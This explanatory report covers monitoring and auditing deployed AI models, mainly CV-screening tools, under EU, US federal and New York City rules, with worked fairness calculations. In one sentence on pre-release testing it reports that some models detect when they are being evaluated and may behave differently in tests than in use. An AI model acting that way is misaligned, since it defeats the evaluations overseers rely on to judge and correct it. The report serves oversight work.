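# Training staff to detect unexpected patterns in deployed AI models and reduce the resulting harm

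## What are staff asked to look for, and who asks it of them?

A deployed model is an AI model in real use, whose outputs affect people. It might score loan applications, pick out welfare claims for investigation, draft letters or rank job applicants. Organisations that run such models increasingly train some of their staff to notice unexpected patterns, which are regularities in a model's behaviour that its makers or users did not intend or foresee, and to act if these patterns do harm. The work covers both older scoring models, which turn a form or a document into a number, and language models, which produce text.

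In an invented but ordinary case, an employer buys a tool that scores CVs and passes the highest scorers to a recruiter. For a year the tool shortlists 20 per cent of the women who apply and 20 per cent of the men. Then the vendor installs an update, and over the next two months the figure for women falls to 12 per cent while the figure for men stays at 20 per cent. These percentages are selection rates, the share of each group that receives the favourable outcome. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, and for women it has fallen from 1 to 0.6. Sex is a protected attribute, which means the law restricts unequal treatment based on it. The ratio may be even lower for some subgroups, such as women over 50.

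The drop is worth investigating, but those numbers don't explain it. The new version may deduct more for gaps in employment, and a gap may be a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for another (here, being a woman who took time out to raise children). Or the employer may have started advertising a different kind of job, and different people applied. That would be drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. If there were few applicants, the drop could also be due to chance.

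### Faults, group differences and odd habits

Suppose the updated tool cannot read CVs laid out in two columns and scores them as though half the applicant's work history were missing. This is a performance fault, because the tool does its job badly whoever the applicant is. To measure the harm from such a fault, a team needs ground truth, meaning the real outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. Hiring provides very little ground truth, because an employer learns only after some months how the people it hired are doing and never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

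A difference between groups is easier to measure, since it only requires comparing two selection rates. But it can appear in a tool that works exactly as designed, so passing technical checks does not show that the tool treats women fairly.

Another category is odd habits. For example, the tool might give slightly higher scores to CVs that end with a list of hobbies. Nobody intended that, and it may well be harmless, unless men list hobbies more often than women do or applicants learn the trick. The categories often overlap. The two-column fault, for example, would also be a group difference if women used that layout more than men.

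Discrimination law distinguishes two ways a gap can arise. In direct discrimination, the protected attribute itself changes the result, as when the tool would score the same CV higher under a man's name. In what European lawyers call indirect discrimination and American lawyers call disparate impact, the tool applies the same neutral rule to everyone, but the rule disadvantages one group more. For example, a deduction for any career break longer than six months disadvantages women more because more women take such breaks. A tester needs to know which kind is in question, because swapping the names on CVs can expose direct discrimination but will not reveal the effect of the career-break rule.

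In the United States, the legal standing of neutral rules with unequal effects is now in dispute. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures are long-standing federal guidance on checking hiring methods for such effects. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because, in its view, they encourage race-conscious decisions through disparate-impact liability. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for federal agencies, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, so a private employer would be unwise to stop checking its hiring methods for unequal effects.

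### Why tests before release are not enough

The employer in the example may well have tested the tool before buying it, but any such test used an earlier version and other applicants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), describes the general problem. Developers run most pre-release tests in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Many AI systems also give different outputs to the same input, so one good test result is weak evidence about later runs. Researchers have also found some models detecting that they were being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in tests than in use. The last two problems mainly affect language models. An older CV-scoring model usually gives the same CV the same score, so its test results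 are more likely to become unreliable because of updates or changes in who applies.

The evidence behind the NIST report is mostly testimony. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from outside government, and one with 157 attendees. (The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216.) The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks into themes. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. This is a reasonable way to find out what worries practitioners, but it can't show how common any failure is. Readers also can't tell whether a remark was one person's view in a breakout group or something everybody in the room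 would have endorsed.

From this material Rao and colleagues drew up six categories of monitoring. Applied to the CV tool, they come out roughly like this:

| Category | Question | In the case of the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Can it still read two-column CVs? |
| Operational | Does service stay consistent across the infrastructure? | Do scores still arrive when applications surge? |
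| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do recruiters know what a score of 70 means? |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Can an applicant raise a score with hidden text? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to laws and directives? | Has the employer told applicants about the tool? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | If many employers buy the tool, does it shut the same people out everywhere? |

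The fall in women's selection rate does not clearly fit any one category in this scheme. It could count as compliance, since discrimination is unlawful. But when a workshop participant asked how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events, Rao and colleagues placed the question under large-scale impacts. An organisation that divides its monitoring this way should record which team is responsible for checking differences between groups, or each team may assume that another is doing it.

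### Who sees what

Monitoring is repeated measurement of a model in use, such as a monthly table of selection rates by sex. An audit is a bounded investigation that applies stated criteria to stated questions, such as whether the update lowered women's scores and, if so, through which feature of the CV. Human oversight means people watching a model's outputs with the power to question, override or stop the model. In hiring, this mostly happens one decision at a time, when a recruiter looks at a score and a CV together. Practitioners do not use these terms consistently. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between the two as an open question.

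The distinction between these words matters because the people who do these jobs see different things. The recruiter sees only the shortlisted CVs, all of which may look fine, and never sees the women the tool dropped. However alert she is, she could still miss the problem. A course on reading CVs more carefully would not help her, because someone has to count how many women and men the tool drops.

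The vendor's developers know what changed in the update and can run the old and new versions side by side, but they may know little about who applies to this employer or what its recruiters do with the scores. According to earlier research that Rao and colleagues cite, developers of large general-purpose models also don't learn how customers use the models unless somebody downstream monitors the use and reports back. An audit team can combine applications, scores and outcomes if someone grants it access to all three.

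Staff who handle complaints hear from rejected applicants, whom the recruiter and the developers seldom meet. These complaints are a skewed sample, because people who do not know that a tool rejected them will not complain about it. One NIST participant also expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys, if anyone did. Five complaints that mention career breaks are still an excellent lead for an audit team, but not a basis for estimating how many people the problem affects.

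Practitioners in the NIST workshops complained that it was uncertain "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". They asked who is responsible for fixing incidents and who can act if anybody finds something. They also wanted organisations to set baselines and then "deviation thresholds", the size of change that triggers a review or a correction. For the CV tool, a plan would have to name someone who can order a mitigation, meaning any change to the model, its use or its consequences that reduces a harm. The obvious one is a rollback to the version before the update, for which the employer probably needs the vendor. Workshop participants also reported difficulty hiring qualified experts and training existing employees, and one warned that an organisation without enough expertise risks "blind spots and overconfidence".

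### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, addresses part of that complaint. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Whether a system is high-risk depends more on how people use it than on what kind of software it is. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, the vendor of the CV tool is the "provider" and the employer is the "deployer".

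Under the current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret an output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also aims for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It singles out systems that give recommendations for people to decide on, which fairly describes the CV tool. Awareness is a modest goal, and whether it makes people less prone to the bias has to be tested in experiments.

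Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the employer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A well-trained recruiter who notices a problem but has no authority to override the score or call for a halt does not meet this requirement. In practice, according to IAPP, firms point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

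The same article sets out roughly how an employer should handle anomalies. The employer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If it has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately, starting with the provider. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when a system from the Annex III list makes or helps make decisions about them, which makes complaints staff more likely to receive useful reports.

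The employer's duty is to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions, so if those instructions never mention comparing selection rates by sex, an employer could argue that it met the duty without ever checking them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. An employer that keeps logs only that long and reviews the tool once a year may find that the records from before the update are gone, leaving it unable to compare results before and after.

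None of this binds the employer yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For recruitment and the other Annex III uses, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU product legislation, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use an older CV tool for years without these duties. Lawyers would have to assess whether an update like the one in the example is a "significant" change.

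One training duty already applies to all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Article 4 covers AI literacy, roughly the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The old wording, which appeared on an earlier version of the European Commission's *Article 4* page, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Legislators said they changed the duty because of the burden on firms, especially small ones. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the original proposal would have dropped the duty on firms and left the Commission and the member states to encourage literacy, but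 the European Parliament refused. The same amending law also adds Article 4a, which lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict conditions.

Article 4's remaining requirements are fairly light. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that a firm needs no standardised course, certificate or AI officer. The regulator does advise keeping records of training, since a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care if harm results. It suggests building up in stages, from basic concepts to role-specific training. A general introductory course might satisfy Article 4 for many employees, but it would not give a recruiter the competence that Article 26 will require to oversee the CV tool.

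### What US federal agencies must do

The closest American rules cover the federal government's own use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before deployment, then monitor it in a way that can detect "unforeseen circumstances", changes to the system, and changes in its context or data. People affected by a decision should, where appropriate, get a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

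M-25-21 is more concrete about training than the AI Act. Operators must have "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that they can interpret the system's output and act on it. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, so a general course on AI would not be enough. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing for a particular system, and small, time-limited pilots are exempt.

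OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to set up a process for staff who use language models to report outputs that violate the administration's principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Bias here means bias in what a language model writes, so it is unclear whether a report about women's selection rates would fit the process.

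The other document bears directly on CV tools, which fall under pre-employment screening, a use that Vought had told agencies to presume is high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memorandum from the personnel agency OPM dated 27 August 2026, advises that agencies can exempt many hiring uses from this presumption. An agency that does so must notify its chief AI officer in writing. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM holds that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI-assisted result. On that view, AI that evaluates applicants is mostly not high-impact, and the minimum practices do not apply. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the aim was to help agencies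 that had been "overly cautious".

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit, told FedScoop that the clearer guidance was broadly welcome. But he objected that a tool which summarises candidates and recommends some of them will strongly influence who gets the job, yet no safeguards are required. He seems to be right, at least about shortlisting. OPM's argument depends on officials reviewing the data independently, and automation bias makes that doubtful. The practices that are not required include operator training, which might make independent review more likely, and monitoring, which might show that it was not happening. An official who reviews only the shortlisted files also can't see the applicants whom the tool left out, like the recruiter in the example.

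## How is an audit of a deployed model scoped?

Scoping an audit means deciding what to count before the counting starts, which is necessary even if the auditor can see every applicant, including those the tool dropped. The auditor has to choose where the system begins and ends, whose cases to include and from which months, which harms and groups to look for, and which measure to use. The employer has to agree what result counts as a problem, what access the auditor gets and who will act on the findings. If any of these choices is poor, a careful audit of the CV tool can miss the fall in women's selection rate, or find it too late for anyone to fix.

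### Which system, which people, which months?

The narrowest audit of the CV tool covers only its shortlist. Suppose the tool passes equal shares of women and men to the recruiter, who then trusts a score of 70 more when it belongs to a man. This audit would show no gap, even though most of the people interviewed are men. To find the gap and its source, the auditor has to follow applicants through to the interview and measure each stage separately, because the final figures alone don't show whether the tool or the recruiter produced it.

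That wider audit is harder to do. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a position paper by Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), lists people's responses to a model's recommendations among the things to audit, but notes that there are no good benchmarks for them.

The choice of period matters just as much. An annual audit done two months after the update would combine ten months in which the tool shortlisted 20 per cent of women with two in which it shortlisted 12 per cent. If applications arrive evenly, women's rate for the year is about 18.7 per cent and their impact ratio is 0.93, which looks acceptable. An audit of only the two months after the update gives a ratio of 0.6, but it covers fewer applicants, so chance could explain more of the gap.

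The auditor must also decide who counts as an applicant. Many employers would want to compare only qualified people. If "qualified" means having no career break longer than six months, the figures leave out the women whom that rule excluded, so the audit can't detect the rule's effect.

### Which harms and which groups?

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an early and detailed procedure for auditing AI inside a company and illustrates it with two invented projects. One is a photo booth that takes the picture when it detects a smile. Even in this seemingly low-stakes project, the failures fall mostly on people who smile differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures where photographs are more formal. The other is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm may break up a family that could have recovered, while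 a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. An audit of this tool needs to count both kinds of error, because a tool that never flagged anyone would raise no false alarms but miss every case.

Similarly, if women and men use two-column layouts equally often, comparing their selection rates will not reveal that the CV tool scores those layouts wrongly. The auditor would have to look for wrongly scored CVs instead.

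Whether a gap shows up also depends on which groups the auditor compares. Suppose that before the update the tool shortlisted 23 per cent of women under 50 and 8 per cent of older women, who made up a fifth of all the women. The overall rate for women is then 20 per cent, the same as for men, and an audit by sex alone finds no gap. But splitting the data further makes the groups smaller, and small groups can show large gaps by chance. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that fixed thresholds therefore raise false alarms about small groups and miss real differences between large ones.

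### Which measure, and what counts as a failure?

The best-known threshold in American hiring is the four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines, federal guidance that the Justice Department now considers unlawful. The rule was never the legal test for discrimination, and the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law has described it as "merely a rule of thumb".

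Any comparison of outcomes can also miss differences in how a model reaches them. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel out. Suppose the CV tool rewards voluntary work, which more women list, and deducts points for career breaks. Women's selection rate could then match men's, but a woman who took a break and did no voluntary work would still be penalised.

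Two reasonable measures of fairness can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, which means it had a higher false positive rate for black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, an auditing tool called AVOIR later supported both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

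An invented example shows how both can be true. Two groups each have 1,000 defendants. In group A 400 reoffend, and in group B 300 do, so their base rates are 40 and 30 per cent. A tool labels each person high-risk or low-risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of those labelled high-risk reoffend and 20 per cent of those labelled low-risk do, so the labels mean the same in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
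|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| of whom reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| of whom do not | 200 | 100 |
| Labelled low-risk | 500 | 750 |
| of whom reoffend | 100 | 150 |
| of whom do not | 400 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

This tool is fair by Northpointe's standard but not by ProPublica's, because among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get the high-risk label.

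Suppose the developer equalises the error rates, so that in both groups the tool flags 60 per cent of the people who reoffend and 20 per cent of those who do not. In group A it flags 240 reoffenders and 120 others, so a high-risk label is right 67 per cent of the time. In group B it flags 180 reoffenders and 140 others, so the label is right only 56 per cent of the time. A judge should therefore read "high-risk" differently for each group, even though the error rates are equal.

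This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let p be a group's base rate, T the share of its reoffenders whom the tool flags, and V the share of flagged people who reoffend. The flagged reoffenders make up pT of the group. If F is the false positive rate, the people flagged by mistake make up (1 − p)F. V is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, and rearranging gives

F = T × p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V.

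If two groups have the same V and the same T but different base rates, F must differ between them unless the tool's flags are never wrong or it flags nobody who reoffends. These exceptions are of little practical use.

The two sides could disagree without either making a statistical mistake, because they were asking different questions. Auditors have to choose between those questions based on the harm involved. If a high-risk label can keep someone in jail, the false positive rate matters a great deal, since it measures how often people who would not have reoffended are labeled high-risk. But a gap in that rate between groups doesn't by itself show that the tool treats similar people differently, because the rate also depends on how common reoffending is in each group. Both analyses also rely on recorded reoffending, which is an imperfect measure of the crimes people commit. Auditors should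 put their choice of measure and their reasons in writing before anyone sees the results, rather than compute every measure and pick the one that looks best.

### What access, and who must act?

An auditor who has only the CV tool's scores and the applicants' sex can show that women's selection rate fell. The auditor needs to run the same CVs through the old and new versions to find out whether the update caused the fall. Seeing which features the model uses helps the auditor find the deduction for career breaks, although an auditor who can submit test CVs might also find it by varying the length of a break.

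According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams typically have full access to the model and its training data. Outside auditors under contract get partial access, regulators get partial or full access, and independent researchers can usually only submit inputs and see the outputs. An employer that leases its CV tool doesn't quite match any of these groups, because it runs the hiring process but has only an outsider's access to the model. It should therefore negotiate access to old versions and change records when it signs the contract.

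Somebody must also be obliged to act on the result. Raji and colleagues advise identifying the decision-makers early, because audit results are often ambiguous, and note that engineers will want to know how close to parity is close enough. For the CV tool, the employer might agree in advance that if women's impact ratio falls below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation, the head of recruitment must suspend the tool until the vendor restores the earlier version. Without such an agreement, people will debate what counts as serious only after a bad result, when those responsible for the tool have a stake in the answer.

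### The stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, drew on auditing practices in aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors expect a trail of documents. Their procedure, SMACTR, is named after the initials of its five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and likely effects, and look at similar systems elsewhere | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
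| Mapping | Identify and interview the people who build the system; begin listing possible failures | Stakeholder map; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the existing records on the data and the model, and ask for missing ones | Checklist; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rank risks by likelihood and severity | Test results; risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the standards set at the start, and agree on changes | Mitigation plan; design history; summary report |

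A model card describes how a model performs and what it is for, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from. The list of possible failures follows failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team works out how each part of a design could fail and what would happen next. The auditors test the most serious risks on the list first. For the CV tool, an interview in the mapping stage might reveal that the new version treats employment gaps differently, which would put career breaks near the top of the list.

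The procedure mainly addresses systems that a company has not yet launched. This is an advantage because the company can still abandon the product, as Raji and colleagues suggest their imaginary firm might do with the child abuse tool. But they showed the method only on invented clients, so they have no evidence that it catches more harms than a less formal review. They also left open how a firm should choose which systems to audit, and acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

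In later work, Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing to continue for as long as a model is in use, with a continually updated estimate of the risk that it is violating a stated limit. They add that fixing a deployed model is more urgent than fixing one in development, and that there may be no time to retrain it fully. Ferrara would use a statistical test suited to the size of each group instead of comparing a single number with a fixed threshold. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria that an auditor can check one by one. In its version of a hiring audit, the auditor examines selection rates only after the employer has shown that it has proper governance and has assessed the risk of bias, which makes it harder to pass the audit on selection rates alone.

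### New York City's narrow audit

A legislature can fix most of an audit's scope in advance, as New York City did with Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

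According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the auditor of a tool that selects people has to compute the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor can leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. No result counts as a failure, and the law doesn't require the employer to change anything, although other discrimination laws still apply.

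The median rule is poorly suited to hiring, where employers mostly care about the top scores. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued before the law took effect that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores most of the distribution of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which went on to conduct many of these audits, so they were criticising a rule that would bring their employer business.

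The required scope excludes age, disability and pregnancy. An auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may publish an audit containing very little information about its own applicants. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use "test data". Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which would provide no information about any tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

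Employers have even more freedom over whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two firms could buy the same CV tool, and only the one that admits to relying on it heavily would need an audit.

This makes the level of compliance very hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, much as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, others may have decided that theirs was exempt, and a few may have posted the report somewhere obscure. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 replied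 that the law did not apply to them. The sample also came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's employers.

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the published reports, and only nine were below 0.8. They suspected that employers were holding back bad results, and auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, all they could find up to November 2024, and reported that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an audit can contain many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the second figure. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so none would have appeared if the law had required a comparison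 by sex alone.

An annual audit of the CV tool soon after the update could report the ratio of 0.93 for the year, and the employer could keep using the tool. Comparing one year's audit with the next might not help either, because Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a tool had changed substantially between audits. Some employers also replaced each old report with the new one.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had found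 one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also found that the department had not consulted the city's technology office or used its own enforcement workbook.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints, training for the staff who handle them and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In a November alert to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale wrote that the department now has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and that businesses should expect more aggressive enforcement. This forecast covers the whole department, so it is only weak evidence that hiring audits will get more attention.

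### When nobody recorded the attribute

All of these comparisons require the auditor to know each person's group, but often nobody has that information. Eighty-three per cent of the New York audits reported that the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several audits the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose the CV tool shortlists 40 of 200 women and 40 of 200 men, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected every one, women's rate would be 40 out of 300, or 13 per cent. If it shortlisted them all, the rate would be 140 out of 300, or 47 per cent. With the men's rate at 20 per cent, women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 2.33. In the real audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70 per cent of the ratios could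 have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share was still 28 per cent.

The obvious remedy is to ask applicants, but European organisations have been wary of holding such data. In July 2026, the European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act, which gives them a legal basis for using the data to detect and correct bias. Providers and deployers of AI can rely on it, whether or not their systems are high-risk. According to the recitals, the permission should be available before the high-risk duties begin so that providers can prepare.

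Article 4a covers what data protection law calls special categories. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* page lists them, including ethnic origin, religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the employer in the example doesn't need Article 4a to compare women with men, though ordinary data protection law still applies. The employer would need it to check whether the update also affected applicants from ethnic minorities.

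The organisation may process the data only in exceptional cases and as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, apply strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, and control and document who has access. It may not pass the data to other parties or let them see it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and its records must explain why it needed the data. If the organisation is a deployer, or a provider of a system that is not high-risk, the bias it is looking for must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination.

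Two of these conditions could make auditors' work harder. If nobody else may see the data, the employer can't simply send applicants' ethnicity to the vendor, and lawyers will have to settle when an outside auditor counts as another party. The employer must also delete the data after a correction, so it may have to collect the data again to check the next update. The article expressly places no duty to look for bias on those relying on the wider permission, so an employer that would rather not know can choose not to collect the data.

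The alternative is to infer the attribute. In the United States, a common method for race and ethnicity combines surnames with addresses. Suppose that, according to census figures, 30 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 70 per cent to group B. Suppose also that members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to live in the applicant's district. The odds of 30 to 70 become 120 to 70, so the method gives the applicant a 63 per cent chance of belonging to group A. The auditor can then assign each person to their most likely group, but it is usually better to divide each person between the groups by probability, counting this applicant as 0.63 of a person in A and 0.37 in B.

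Such guesses can hide real gaps. If the true selection rates are 20 and 12 per cent, and a fifth of the people assigned to each group really belong to the other, the auditor will measure 18.4 and 13.6 per cent. The impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.74, and with somewhat more errors it would pass the four-fifths rule. This assumes random errors, but the errors often aren't random. Members of a minority who live in mostly majority districts are the most likely to be assigned to the wrong group. If they also tend to have CVs that score well, leaving them out lowers the minority's measured selection rate, and the audit exaggerates the gap.

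Surnames also change on marriage, and many people have mixed backgrounds. First names indicate sex fairly well when they are common and in a familiar language, but poorly when both sexes use them or the reference list lacks them. In Europe, an inferred ethnicity would probably count as sensitive data too, so guessing may not avoid the conditions in Article 4a. An employer that infers attributes should ask a sample of applicants to state theirs voluntarily, and compare the answers with the guesses. People who answer may differ from those who don't, but the comparison still gives the auditor some idea of how often the method is wrong, and for whom.

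## How do teams measure whether a model treats groups differently?

Once a team knows or can reasonably estimate each applicant's group, it can do the basic comparison in a spreadsheet in a few minutes. Interpreting the result takes longer and is easier to get wrong.

Suppose a screening tool shortlists 600 of the 1,500 applicants in group A and 150 of the 500 in group B.

### How big is the gap?

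The selection rates are 600/1,500 = 40 per cent for group A and 150/500 = 30 per cent for group B. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8. At group A's rate, the tool would have shortlisted 200 members of group B, 50 more than it did. Shortlisting 10 more would have satisfied the rule.

The difference and the ratio are easy to confuse. Even *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule, which is a limit on the ratio, as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between two rates. A team that programmed it that way would pass this tool, because the difference is only 0.10, and would also pass a tool that shortlisted 15 per cent of group A and nobody from group B.

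The ratio also depends on which outcome the team counts. If a lender approves 98 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which looks close to equal treatment. The same lender refuses 2 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B, so members of group B are five times as likely to be refused. When most people get the favourable outcome, a team should compare refusal rates as well.

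The rule also doesn't account for the number of people involved, which is why Ferrara objects to fixed thresholds. If each group has ten applicants, shortlisting four from one and three from the other gives a ratio of 0.75, and shortlisting one more person from the second group would raise it to 1. If each group has 10,000, rates of 40 and 36 per cent give a ratio of 0.9, which passes even though 400 fewer people in one group got through and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

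The rule may also soon lose its official basis. According to Ogletree Deakins, an American employment law firm, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal then went to the White House for review. The impact ratio is still useful for describing a gap either way, but a team needs a better reason for choosing 0.8 as its limit than its past use in the guidelines.

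### Could chance have produced it?

Even if the tool ignored group membership, the two selection rates would rarely match exactly, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. A significance test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce.

The tool shortlisted 750 of the 2,000 applicants, or 37.5 per cent. If group made no difference, every applicant would have a 0.375 chance of getting through. The variance of one such yes-or-no outcome is 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234. The variance of a group's selection rate is that figure divided by the number of people in the group, and the variance of the difference between two independent rates is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance:

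standard error = √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/1,500 + 1/500)) = 0.025.

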